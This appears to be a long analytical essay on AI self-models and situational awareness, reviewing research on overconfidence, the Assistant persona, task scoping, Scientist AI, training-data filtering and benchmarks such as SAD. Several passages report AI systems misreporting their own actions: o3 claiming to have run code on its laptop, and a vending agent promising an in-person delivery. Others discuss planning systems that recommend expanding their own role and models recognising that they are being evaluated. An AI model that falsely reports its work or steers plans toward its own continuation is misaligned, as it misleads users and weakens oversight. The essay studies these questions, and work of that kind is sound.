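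An overconfident contestant has a *k* above zero. Johnson and Fowler proved that when *r*/*c* is above 3/2, a population is stable only if everyone overrates themselves by exactly ε. Below 1/3, underconfidence can take over. Between those values, overconfidence and underconfidence can coexist, and an accurate population is stable only if ε is small enough. When the errors follow a bell curve instead, selection favors overconfidence whenever *r*/*c* is above about 0.7, and accuracy is stable only at one exact value of *r*/*c*.

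Suppose that ε is 1, that differences in strength follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that all the rivals overrate themselves by 1. A contestant who does the same wins the prize in 50% of encounters and fights in about 48%. An accurate contestant wins it in about 33% and fights in 32%. Their average payoffs are

overconfident: 0.500r − 0.477c

accurate: 0.329r − 0.324c

If the prize is worth 4 and a fight costs 2, the overconfident contestant averages 1.05 and the accurate one 0.67. If the prize is worth only 1, the overconfident contestant averages −0.45 and the accurate one −0.32, so accuracy is better. A contestant who never claimed anything would do better than either.

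An overconfident contestant gains at its rivals' expense. With a prize of 4, contestants would average 1.32 each if they all assessed themselves accurately. A lone overconfident contestant among them would average 1.69, but if everyone were overconfident, the average would fall to 1.05. Each contestant does better by being overconfident, even though they would all do better if none of them were.

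### False belief or willingness to take risks?

The main objection is that a contestant with accurate beliefs could behave the same way. In the model, a contestant who overrates their strength by 1 unit makes the same choices as one who knows their strength but claims the prize unless the rival seems more than 1 unit stronger.

In the numerical example, that is a sensible policy. A rival who seems up to 1 unit stronger is actually weaker 72% of the time, because every error is a full unit and small differences in strength are more common than large ones. A contestant who allowed for this would claim the prize. Overconfidence therefore makes up for a poor decision rule, which compares apparent strengths and ignores the size of the errors, the prize and the cost. (With errors that follow a bell curve, a rival who seems stronger usually is, but claiming can still pay because the rival may hold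 back.)

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, make the general point. If missing an opportunity costs *z* times as much as a failed attempt, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the probability of success is above

1 / (1 + z)

When *z* is 99, the threshold is 1%. In McKay and Efferson's example, George Clooney knows that 2% of women would welcome an approach from him, so he approaches every woman he meets and 98% of them slap him. He looks very overconfident, but his beliefs are accurate. They conclude that behaviour alone is poor evidence of what someone believes, and that a false belief is useful only if something limits the ability to form accurate ones.

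Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, reply that brains do have such limits. People cannot keep track of every probability and cost, and a built-in bias may be faster, use less energy or evolve more easily than careful calculation. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, still found the existing explanations inadequate, and suggested that a better theory might have to explain how the limits evolved.

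AI agents also tend to overrate their chances, but their developers can correct an agent's estimate and decide separately how much risk it should take, which evolution may have been unable to do. The model therefore gives developers little reason to want an agent with false beliefs, though it suggests that competition could reward one that acts boldly.

Psychologists have a related dispute over whether false beliefs are good for people. In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people typically overrate their qualities, their control over events and their future, and that these "positive illusions" make them happier and more productive. Critics such as Randall Colvin and Jack Block questioned the evidence. Colvin, Block and David Funder later reported that people who rated themselves more favourably than others rated them tended to have poorer social skills. In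 2009 Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett reviewed false beliefs that evolution might have favoured and concluded that positive illusions were the only convincing candidate. The evolutionary explanation is that optimism is an advantage when success brings large benefits and failure does little harm, but the philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that this fits the data on unrealistic optimism badly.

### The assistant as a character

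A language model's self-model may be something like a fictional character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how this could happen:

1. A model first learns to predict text, which requires it to represent many kinds of people and characters.
2. Developers then train it on conversations, which refines one of these characters, the Assistant.
3. When a user writes something, the model produces what the Assistant would say.

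If this is right, the Assistant is a self-model in the sense that it guides the model's behaviour. It is inexact because it represents a helpful conversationalist with opinions and sometimes feelings, rather than a network that predicts text.

Several studies suggest that the Assistant has a special place among the characters a model can play. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.1 70B played various characters and judged which texts each would claim to have written. The paper concludes that if the model has a self at all, it is the Assistant. According to *Many Are My Names* (2026), a model forms other characters by adding to the Assistant rather than starting from scratch. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to Assistant-like behaviour. When they kept the activations from drifting away from this direction,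 the models behaved more steadily in situations that would otherwise have led to harmful answers.

The Anthropic result is the best evidence that the Assistant character is useful, since the character seems to keep the model's behaviour consistent. But none of these studies compared it with a more accurate self-model, so they don't show that its inaccuracies help.

Some descriptions of the Assistant can become true because the model acts on them. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund's group trained a model on text saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but gave it no examples of such answers. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. A model that learns that AI assistants are polite may likewise become polite.

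This doesn't work for facts about bodies and equipment. Marks and colleagues mention that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Human emotions may be a problem too. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did, though the panic may not have been the cause.

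The character may also not account for everything that drives the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide the next task, with heads for a probability problem about dice and tails for helping to poison a city's water. They had the model continue the user's message instead of replying as the Assistant. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas in variants of this test the version without assistant training typically gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had influenced text that was meant to be the user's. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

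### Which errors matter?

An error in a self-model is harmless if no decision the agent faces turns on the part that is wrong. For each decision *d*, compare the action *a* that the agent takes with the action *a*\* that it would take if it corrected the error. The average cost of the error is

Σ p(d) × [V(a*) − V(a)]

where *p*(*d*) is how often the decision comes up and *V* is the value of what the action actually brings about. If correcting the error would never change the agent's action, the cost is zero.

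For example, when Marks and colleagues asked Claude why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Wrongly implying that it had a body did not affect the explanation. But when the vending agent made the same sort of mistake, it promised a delivery it could not make. Similarly, o3's false claim to have run a test on a laptop becomes a problem when someone relies on that test.

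An inaccurate self-model can also help an agent, because an error in a belief may offset a fault in how the agent makes decisions. In the contest for a prize of 4, correcting an agent's overconfidence without changing its decision rule would lower its average payoff from 1.05 to 0.67. A developer who corrects an agent's beliefs about itself therefore also has to check how the agent acts on them.

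Developers can sometimes measure how much an inaccurate self-model hurts an agent's performance by giving the agent a more accurate one, much as Piefke and colleagues compared the learned schema with an exact copy. But the result applies only to the decisions they tested. For example, an assistant that wrongly expects to remember today's conversation can answer single questions just as well, but during a month-long project it may fail to write down what it will need the next day.

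## Can tasks be set up so that facts about the AI's situation do not matter?

Task scoping means defining an AI system's task, inputs and outputs so that the system can succeed without knowing facts about its own situation. For example, if an assistant wrongly expects to remember today's conversation, its developers could have a program save the assistant's notes every evening and return them the next morning. They wouldn't have to correct the assistant's error.

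Let *X* be everything the system receives, *S* a fact about its situation and *Y* the right output. The system loses nothing by not knowing *S* if

P(Y | X, S) = P(Y | X)

This means that someone who has the input would learn nothing more about the right output from *S*. Developers can pick a task for which this is true, or make it true by putting the relevant fact in the input. For example, a system needs to know today's date to answer "What is the date tomorrow?", but not to answer "What date follows 28 February 2027?"

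### Predictors with fixed inputs

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a well-known narrow system in science. It takes a protein's amino acid sequence, along with the sequences of related proteins, and outputs the positions of the protein's atoms. The answer depends on chemistry, so AlphaFold does not need the date, the user's identity or a description of itself. It also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, which is a little like knowing its own abilities, but it learned to do this by comparing its predictions with known structures.

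GraphCast, another DeepMind program, can forecast the weather without information about when it is running. It receives the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses its prediction as a new input, repeating the process to forecast up to ten days ahead. It also receives the time of day and time of year of the weather it is forecasting, because they affect sunlight. Given measurements from 1990, it would forecast the weather of 1990 just as it forecasts tomorrow's weather from today's measurements.

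Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that most scientific investigations concern a single field, so specialised networks might be enough for many of them, at least for now. Much of the work on Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks is harder to give to a specialised network. Devising a business strategy, for example, has no standard input format, and nobody has thousands of solved examples to train on.

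### General ability from many services

Drexler (2019) proposed a way to cover the untidy tasks too. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that AI could become fully general as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job such as translating text or designing a part. When someone needed something new, other services would develop a system to provide it. Because no single job requires every ability, he saw little practical reason to build one self-directed agent that has them all.

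In this arrangement, developers control what each service knows by controlling what goes into it. If information is in neither a service's training nor its inputs, the service can only infer it, and Drexler argues that inference has limits. Someone who knew physics but no language could not work out the text of a Wikipedia article. A service also can't pass on information it doesn't have, even if people can't read its messages to other services. Developers can also separate learning from doing, so that a service remembers nothing from one job to the next.

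For example, a self-driving car that learned only from its own trips would need a memory of them. Drexler describes manufacturers that instead collect the experience of a whole fleet, train one system on it and send the result to every car. A fleet of 1,000 cars gathers a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time one car would take. Each car still needs to track its position on the road, but it doesn't need a record of its past trips.

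But a bounded job may require broad knowledge. A translation system only turns one text into another, yet to do this well it has to know about sports, chemistry, jokes and people's motives. Drexler accepts this, and argues that broad knowledge can be safe when training focuses a system on one task. Suppose a company asks a translation system to translate a letter about replacing the system. It may have read a great deal about AI companies and may recognise itself in the letter, but it doesn't need to, because the correct translation is the same either way.

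Drexler also doubted that anyone would gain much by training one undifferentiated system both to converse and to drive. But his own evidence from translation suggested that a more general system might not need to be larger. Google had trained one network to handle 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), no more than it had used for a single pair. The shared network did almost as well as the best single-pair networks. Twelve separate networks of that size would have had 3.3 billion parameters in total.

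Large language models have since taken this much further, and Drexler has acknowledged that they significantly, but not decisively, weaken his argument that a single general system would be harder to build. Carlsmith notes that general systems are also easier to coordinate than many specialists and can adapt when a job changes. Specialists can still do better where a developer can optimise heavily for one function, just as the best cameras are better than the one in a phone.

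### A company run by separate modules

In his example of a chief executive's long-term planning, Carlsmith divides the work among several modules:

1. One generates possible plans.
2. Another predicts how each plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
3. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical.
4. A fourth breaks the chosen plan into smaller tasks and assigns them to other systems.

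The earnings module needs facts about customers, competitors and the company's finances. The legal module needs the plan, the law and examples of human judgement. None of the modules needs information about which model it is, who trained it or whether it will still be running next year. People could do some of the modules' work.

Carlsmith objects that this is not a complete solution, because the modules together form a planner with strategic awareness. The combined system finds plans that raise earnings and predicts their consequences, including the consequences of gaining power over rivals. Its designers would have built it to do this. So the modules may lack self-locating information while the company's planning system has all the knowledge of power that worried Carlsmith.

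The system's plans may also involve the system itself. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online essay, considers a company's AI that only recommends plans for using the company's resources. The AI is one of those resources and may be uniquely good at what it does, so the best plan may well give it a larger role. The planning module can recommend this without recognising itself, as long as it has the information that the company owns a fast and cheap planning system. A plan that keeps this system running could score well for the same reason as a plan that keeps the company's best factory open.

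### A scientist that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues propose removing the planner. Their "Scientist AI" would have no built-in situational awareness and no lasting goals. One part, the world model, would produce theories that explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, would take a question and a possible answer and return the probability that the answer is true.

The method is Bayesian, which means that it weighs every plausible theory by the evidence instead of choosing one. A theory's weight is proportional to

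P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

so, as with AIXI, simpler explanations count for more. The probability of an answer is then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory)

Suppose one theory of a disease has a weight of 0.75 and implies that a drug has an 80% chance of working, while its rival has a weight of 0.25 and implies a 20% chance. The system would answer 65%.

It could also help to choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues suggest favouring those with a high expected information gain:

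entropy of the theories now − average entropy after the result

If two theories are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. An experiment that would turn out the same way under both theories provides no information. One that gives a positive result 80% of the time under the first theory and 20% under the second provides 0.28 bits on average, and one that always tells them apart provides the full bit. This calculation uses no facts about the computer that does it. People would then carry out the chosen experiment and add the result to the data.

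Each question would go to a fresh copy of the AI with no memory of earlier questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden agent might still infer its situation from the wording of a question, so they would avoid mentioning the AI where possible and otherwise state in the question that the AI is cut off from the world.

This stipulation can make a forecast inaccurate when publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of collapse if nobody publishes a forecast, and a 30% chance if a trusted AI publishes one that alarms the bank's customers. An AI that answers as though nobody will read its forecast will say 5%, which is far too low if the published forecast alarms customers. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the AI judge whether releasing the first copy's answer could cause harm. That may prevent a disaster, but it doesn't produce an accurate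 public forecast, which requires someone to consider who will see the answer and how they will react.

Users could also turn the system into an agent. They could ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, have a program carry out the answer, and include the results in the next question. After enough rounds, the input would contain a history of the system's actions and their effects, giving the system the situational awareness that its designers had left out. Bengio and colleagues suggest guardrails against this, but say that technical measures alone cannot prevent it.

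The full design also remains a research plan. When Bengio and colleagues published it, researchers had used these methods to generate theories only in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. The design is therefore good evidence that much of science can be described as a task without an agent, but it doesn't show that such a system would match an agent's results on the same budget.

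### Leaving facts out of the training text

Developers could also train a general model but withhold the facts that would reveal its situation. They could filter out text about AI, or use only text written before a certain date. A model trained on text up to 2000 would have read nothing about modern language models. Developers could even teach the model that it is human.

An early cut-off would leave the model with much less text to learn from and no knowledge of later science or software. The false belief could also lead it to make promises it can't keep, as the vending agent did.

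Filtering can be more selective. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about dangerous biology from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They found no loss of unrelated abilities, and the models were highly resistant to later attempts to teach them the missing material. But the models could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

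This is encouraging evidence that a narrow subject can be removed without much loss of other abilities, but facts about AI would be harder to remove. They appear throughout recent news, fiction, business writing and computer code, and a model that helps people build AI systems needs many of them. The result about prompts is also a problem for any system that can search the web, because a single page could supply what the filter removed.

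A capable model may infer the withheld facts from permitted ones, as Carlsmith warned. Drexler's example of the Wikipedia article shows that such inference has limits, but the example is extreme. A model that reads a file dated 2026 can infer that its training text is out of date, and if it receives thousands of requests in the same format, it may guess that it is not a human employee. Filtering is therefore more likely to work for a system whose inputs are also restricted than for one that has free use of a computer.

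### What a software repair requires

Besides coding, Carlsmith's examples of work that may not need situational awareness include studying the internals of neural networks and fixing security flaws. He thinks developers should explore this option but doesn't rely on it.

A software repair shows which facts a coding system could do without. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when they click "pay" twice. An AI agent receives a copy of the shop's code, a description of the fault and a test that reproduces it. It has to return a change that passes the test without breaking anything else. One solution is to give each order a unique number and reject a second payment with the same number.

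| Fact | Can the agent do without it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it is and who trained it | Yes | The correct change is the same for any model |
| What its training rewarded | Yes | The description says what the code should do |
| Whether this is a real job or an evaluation | Yes, on an isolated copy | The same change is correct in both cases |
| Today's date | Usually | This fault doesn't depend on it, but an expired security certificate would |
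| Which versions of the payment software the shop uses | No | A change that works with one version may fail with another |
| Which files it can edit and which commands it can run | No | It would plan steps that it can't carry out |
| What it has already tried | No, in a long repair | It would repeat failed attempts |
| Whether its commands reach real customers' accounts | Only on an isolated copy | On the live system, a test payment would charge someone |

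The developers can supply most of the necessary facts in the instructions. The software versions are facts about the shop, and the developers can list earlier attempts in a log without naming who made them. Tests can replace some of the agent's knowledge of its own abilities. The isolated copy simplifies the job most, because the agent should do the same thing whether the run is a rehearsal or real.

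Stopping the agent from learning the unnecessary facts is harder. The code may contain dates, comments that mention an AI assistant, or a connection to an AI company's service. Removing all of these would take work and might break the program. The shop has little reason to pay for this if all it wants is a working checkout.

The division also depends on where the job ends. If the shop asks the agent to install the change, watch for new failures and keep payments working all month, the agent needs to know the time, which of its changes are live, who can approve the next one and what will happen to customers if it goes offline. The shop could put a person in charge of this and give the agent one repair at a time, but then each repair would have to wait for that person.

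### Why buyers want agents

That delay is central to the case for agents in Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" only gives people information, and they decide what to do with it. Branwen argues that customers mostly want the action, so a tool is a poor substitute. For example, they want to be driven to their destination, not given excellent directions.

He also applies Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a share *h* of the time and the AI does the rest *k* times faster than before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

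1 / [h + (1 − h) / k]

In a trading system where a human causes half the delay, an AI that becomes ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed. The faster the AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing the human.

Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people used chess programs during games, the players at first chose most of the moves. They contributed less as the programs improved, and Branwen writes that by around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

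Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The same reasoning applies to facts about a system's situation. An ideal system could ignore any fact that didn't help it, so not knowing the fact would never improve its performance. A real system, however, might be distracted by what it knows.

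But being an agent doesn't require every kind of self-knowledge. Many of the "actions" that Branwen describes happen inside a system or its training, such as choosing which part of an input to examine, how long to compute or which examples to learn from. To choose well, a system needs information about the problem and how its work is going, but it doesn't need to know which company built it. Branwen's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect systems that act than systems that understand their own training.

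So far, the market has mostly fit Branwen's argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. By 2026, the leading companies' main products were general models that customers could run as agents. Narrow systems remained important in fields such as protein and weather prediction, where the inputs are standard and there is plenty of data for checking the outputs.

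Drexler was also partly right. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one independent agent. But a single general model now provides many of those services. A company can switch it from translation to programming by changing its instructions and tools. The jobs are bounded, as Drexler proposed, but the model brings the same broad knowledge to each, including whatever it has learned about AI systems like itself.

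## How much does awareness of the situation add to performance where it has been measured?

The more that facts about AI systems improve a model's work, the more developers would lose by withholding them. Researchers have studied a related question in pilots, air traffic controllers and other human operators for decades, but experiments on AI agents are recent and few.

### Testing pilots and controllers

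For human operators, the usual term is "situation awareness". The most widely used definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is in one's surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, an air traffic controller perceives two aircraft at the same height, understands that their paths cross, and projects that they will come too close in two minutes.

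Endsley's method of measuring this uses a simulator:

1. The operator flies the aircraft or directs the traffic as usual.
2. At a moment the operator can't predict, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the displays.
3. The operator answers questions, such as where the nearest aircraft are and which of them will soon need an instruction.
4. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's records and restarts the simulation.

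Researchers then calculate the correlation between operators' awareness scores and their performance. In other methods, researchers ask the questions while the simulation is running or after it ends.

### Why the reviews disagree

Endsley's review, published online before its formal publication in 2021, combined results from dozens of papers and reported an average correlation of 0.46 between awareness and performance across three ways of measuring awareness. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that this average included only correlations that were positive and statistically significant, or nearly so.

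Endsley left out the other correlations because not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. For example, knowing the weather at the destination won't help a pilot hold a steady height. But she judged relevance by the strength of the results instead of deciding in advance which correlations should matter. In a typical study, with 24 participants, a correlation has to be at least 0.34 to be significant on a one-sided test and 0.27 to be nearly significant, so the average excluded weaker ones.

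Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that a study of typical size has a 41% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.29. If a paper reports three such correlations, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or 79%.

When Bakdash and colleagues used every correlation reported in 38 of the same papers, the average fell to 0.29. Bakdash and different co-authors then searched the literature systematically and found an average of 0.26.

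| Analysis | Correlations included | Average | Plausible range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley | Significant or nearly significant ones | 0.46 | – | 21% |
| Reanalysis of 38 of her papers | All 241 reported | 0.29 | −0.19 to 0.66 | 8% |
| Systematic review of 77 papers | 678 | 0.26 | −0.15 to 0.60 | 7% |

The last column is the square of the average correlation. For the systematic review, it is

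0.26² = 0.0676

so differences in measured awareness account for about 7% of the variance in performance, and the other 93% goes with other things. If both scores follow bell curves, the more aware of two randomly chosen operators will perform better about 58% of the time. With a correlation of 0.46, the figure would be 65%.

The ranges suggest that awareness goes with much better performance in some settings and with no improvement, or slightly worse performance, in others. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer synthesis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive relation between awareness and performance.

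These correlations probably understate how much operators depend on awareness. Trained operators differ less from one another than they would from someone with no awareness at all, and a controller who didn't know where any of the aircraft were couldn't do the job. Awareness scores are also noisy, and a correlation captures only the straight-line part of a relation. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) found a curved relation between a team's awareness and its performance. But skilled operators may be both more aware and better at the task for other reasons, so the correlations don't show that training people to be more aware would improve their work.

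### Explaining failure after the fact

In 2004, the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the more basic criticism that "loss of situation awareness" often just renames an accident. Once investigators know that an aircraft hit a mountain, they can always say that the crew were not aware of the mountain. This adds nothing to the fact of the crash unless someone can say beforehand what the crew needed to be aware of and how they would lose that awareness.

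Freezing a simulator partly answers this criticism, because the experimenter records the awareness score before knowing how the operator will perform. But Bakdash and colleagues point out that selecting results by significance brings the problem back. If researchers can dismiss any weak correlation as irrelevant, no result can count against the theory.

This research is also limited as evidence about AI, because it measures only knowledge of the task. For AI, situational awareness also includes knowledge of what the system is and how developers train and test it. The questions in these studies concern aircraft, traffic and instruments, and the closest they come to self-locating information is the position of the pilot's own aircraft. Everyone in the studies knew that they were a person in a simulator. Because that knowledge never varied, correlations could not measure its effect on performance.

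### Telling a model less about its task

Researchers can change what an AI model is told and keep everything else the same. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this in *GDPval* with OpenAI's test of paid professional work. The tasks come from 44 occupations and take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without being told which is which.

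In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length. They removed details such as where to find specific data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and what format the client expected. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

All of those details were about the job, and a human consultant would have needed them too. Neither the full nor the shortened version had to include which model GPT-5 was or who had trained it. The result is good evidence that context about the task matters, but it doesn't show whether facts about the system matter.

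In another experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 general instructions to turn its finished documents into images and inspect them. The instructions also included a few facts about its working conditions, such as that links would not work where the client viewed the files. The share of attempts in which GPT-5 inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. GPT-5 could already inspect images but rarely did, perhaps out of habit rather than ignorance of its abilities. The experiment did not test the effect of the facts separately from that of the instruction to inspect.

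### Telling an agent its budget

A budget is closer to a fact about the agent's situation, because it determines how long the agent can keep working. It doesn't reveal what the agent is.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a running count of their remaining searches and page visits. They tested three models on three sets of hard questions, and accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine cases. With the counter and only 10 uses of each tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of one set correctly, about the same as its 12.6% with 100 uses and no counter. Without the counter, it often stopped early because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

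But the agents with the counter also received advice on how to search at different budget levels and a reminder to make the best use of what they had, so the improvement could have come from the advice.

Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, addressed this problem with a placebo. They had a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, repair 136 faulty programs four times under each condition. In some conditions, they stopped the model at 1,532 tokens (words or parts of words), enough for about two attempts. They told the model about the limit in some runs and gave it a neutral sentence of similar length in others.

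| Extra sentence | Limit enforced? | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% |
| States the budget | No | 76.5% |
| None | Yes | 53.5% |
| Neutral | Yes | 60.7% |
| States the budget | Yes | 57.9% |

Stating an enforced budget seems to improve the result by 4.4 points over adding no sentence, but the result is 2.8 points worse than with the neutral sentence (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). The neutral sentence alone added 7.2 points, several times the gains in the search experiment, which had no placebo.

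However, the neutral sentence described the model's task as one of a batch of automated program-repair evaluations. This is unrelated to the budget, but it gave the model a fact about its situation that safety researchers care about, namely that it was being tested. Nabi and colleagues treat the 7.2 points as the effect of adding any sentence. They may be right, since the sentence about the budget also improved performance compared with adding no sentence. But their main comparison can't rule out that the model did better because it learned that it was in an evaluation. A second placebo on an unrelated subject, such as the weather, would help separate these explanations.

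The two experiments also gave the agents different decisions to make. A search agent has to choose when to stop, and the number of searches left is relevant to that choice. The programming agent had to submit a complete program every turn and had room for only about two programs, so it could do little with information about how much room was left. An agent on a long project has many more choices for which this kind of information is relevant.

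Some agents manage budgets badly. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to build cheap tools that could do a task in their place. Some did much better when the researchers let them go over budget. Others, including GPT-5.6 Sol, still did poorly. Its tool for one task scored about half as well as the model did when it performed the task directly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to estimate at each step how much more of their budget they would need. An agent's general strength correlated with the quality of its estimates at only about 0.35. That figure is rough because it comes from five agents, but it fits the view that agents can be strong without tracking their resources well.

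### What a model knows about being a model

The best-known test of AI situational awareness is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has more than 12,000 questions in 16 tasks. For some questions, the model reads a text and judges whether it would most likely have seen it in pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. For another, given as an example in Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD*, the model has to say how many tokens a phrase contains.

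Newer models score higher on a version with five of the tasks. According to TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness*, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 47%, Claude 3 Opus 67%, o1-preview 75%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 85%.

A model with a high overall score can still do poorly on some kinds of questions. In Inspect Evals' *SAD*, Claude 3 Opus, after a reminder that it was a language model, scored 95% on questions that a model might wrongly answer as though it were human. It scored 52% on whether its answers would feed into an evaluation, about what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions.

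High scores on tests of situational awareness may also partly reflect memorisation. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, object that these tests don't separate it from self-knowledge. A model could answer some of SAD's questions by recalling what it has read about language models. SAD is therefore not a pure test of self-knowledge, but a model that correctly applies such facts to itself does have self-knowledge, however it learned them.

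SAD scores are only loosely related to general ability. DeepSeek R1, one of the strongest reasoning models when it came out in January 2025, scored 56% on the short version, the same as Claude Instant 1.2 from 2023. Its developers may have trained it less to describe itself. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a wider range of abilities, using some questions from SAD. More advanced models tended to do better overall, but models with similar general ability could differ considerably. Models with higher overall scores tended to do worse on two of the 15 abilities: listing which facts they had used to solve a problem, and giving consistent answers about themselves.

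More training text and better reasoning could improve both a model's situational awareness and its performance, so even a close correlation between the two would not show that awareness makes a model more capable. To find out what awareness contributes, researchers would have to change it and measure the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to isolate how knowing facts about itself affects a system's performance on valuable work. SAD can be run with or without a prompt reminding the model that it is a language model, but its questions test awareness rather than useful work.

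A direct test could give agents the same professional tasks with a true description of the model, a false one, an unrelated sentence of the same length, or nothing extra. It would need to be large, because the interval in the budget experiment extended about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing the interval to 1 point either side would take about 12 times as many tasks, or roughly 1,600. GDPval has only 1,320, and experts needed more than an hour for each comparison, so programming tasks with automatic tests would be a more practical place to start.

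Such a test would measure how much a model gains from being told facts about itself, but not how much worse it would perform if it had never learned them. A leading model has already learned a great deal about AI systems in training, and leaving a sentence out of the prompt doesn't remove that knowledge. Measuring the difference would require training two otherwise similar models, one without these facts, and comparing their performance.

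## What would ignorance of the situation cost in AI research, strategy and negotiation?

Until someone compares models trained with and without facts about AI systems, the only way to estimate how much ignorance would hurt an agent's performance is to list the facts it might lack, identify the decisions that depend on them, and look at what happened when agents lacked them. AI research, strategy and negotiation are worth comparing because all three can bring power and each depends on different facts.

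### Research with a clear measure of success

An agent that does AI research might not know what its colleagues have tried, how much computing time it has, how its work will be scored, or which model it is. Only the first three affect which experiment it should run next.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They started from a written briefing that described the fault, named the tests and the small model's starting scores, and listed the rules. Each agent then repeated a cycle:

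1. Read a shared survey of earlier research, and a forum and leaderboard with the other agents' results.
2. Choose a training method and write a short paper describing it.
3. Once a monitoring model has approved the code, train the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. Send the result to a separate program for scoring, and post the score.

Every cycle began in a fresh session, so an agent knew about its earlier work only from a notes file and the shared records.

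The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 40%, 40% and 5% on three tests would score 20% overall (the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05), and a method that brought no improvement on one of the tests would score zero, however well it did on the others.

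The leading methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents didn't know about. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' methods outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

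Chen and colleagues also measured how much some of the shared information helped. On sycophancy, agents scored 17.1% without the forum, compared with 23.3% with it, and 20.7% without the literature survey, compared with 29.4% with it. Removing either one reduced the improvement by more than a quarter. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. These figures are rough because each condition was run only once.

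In these runs, the agent lacked information about the project, not about itself. Only one rule referred to the agent itself, and it banned training data that the agent or any other leading model had written. To obey that rule, an agent has to recognise its own writing as forbidden, but the developers could have avoided this by listing the permitted sources instead.

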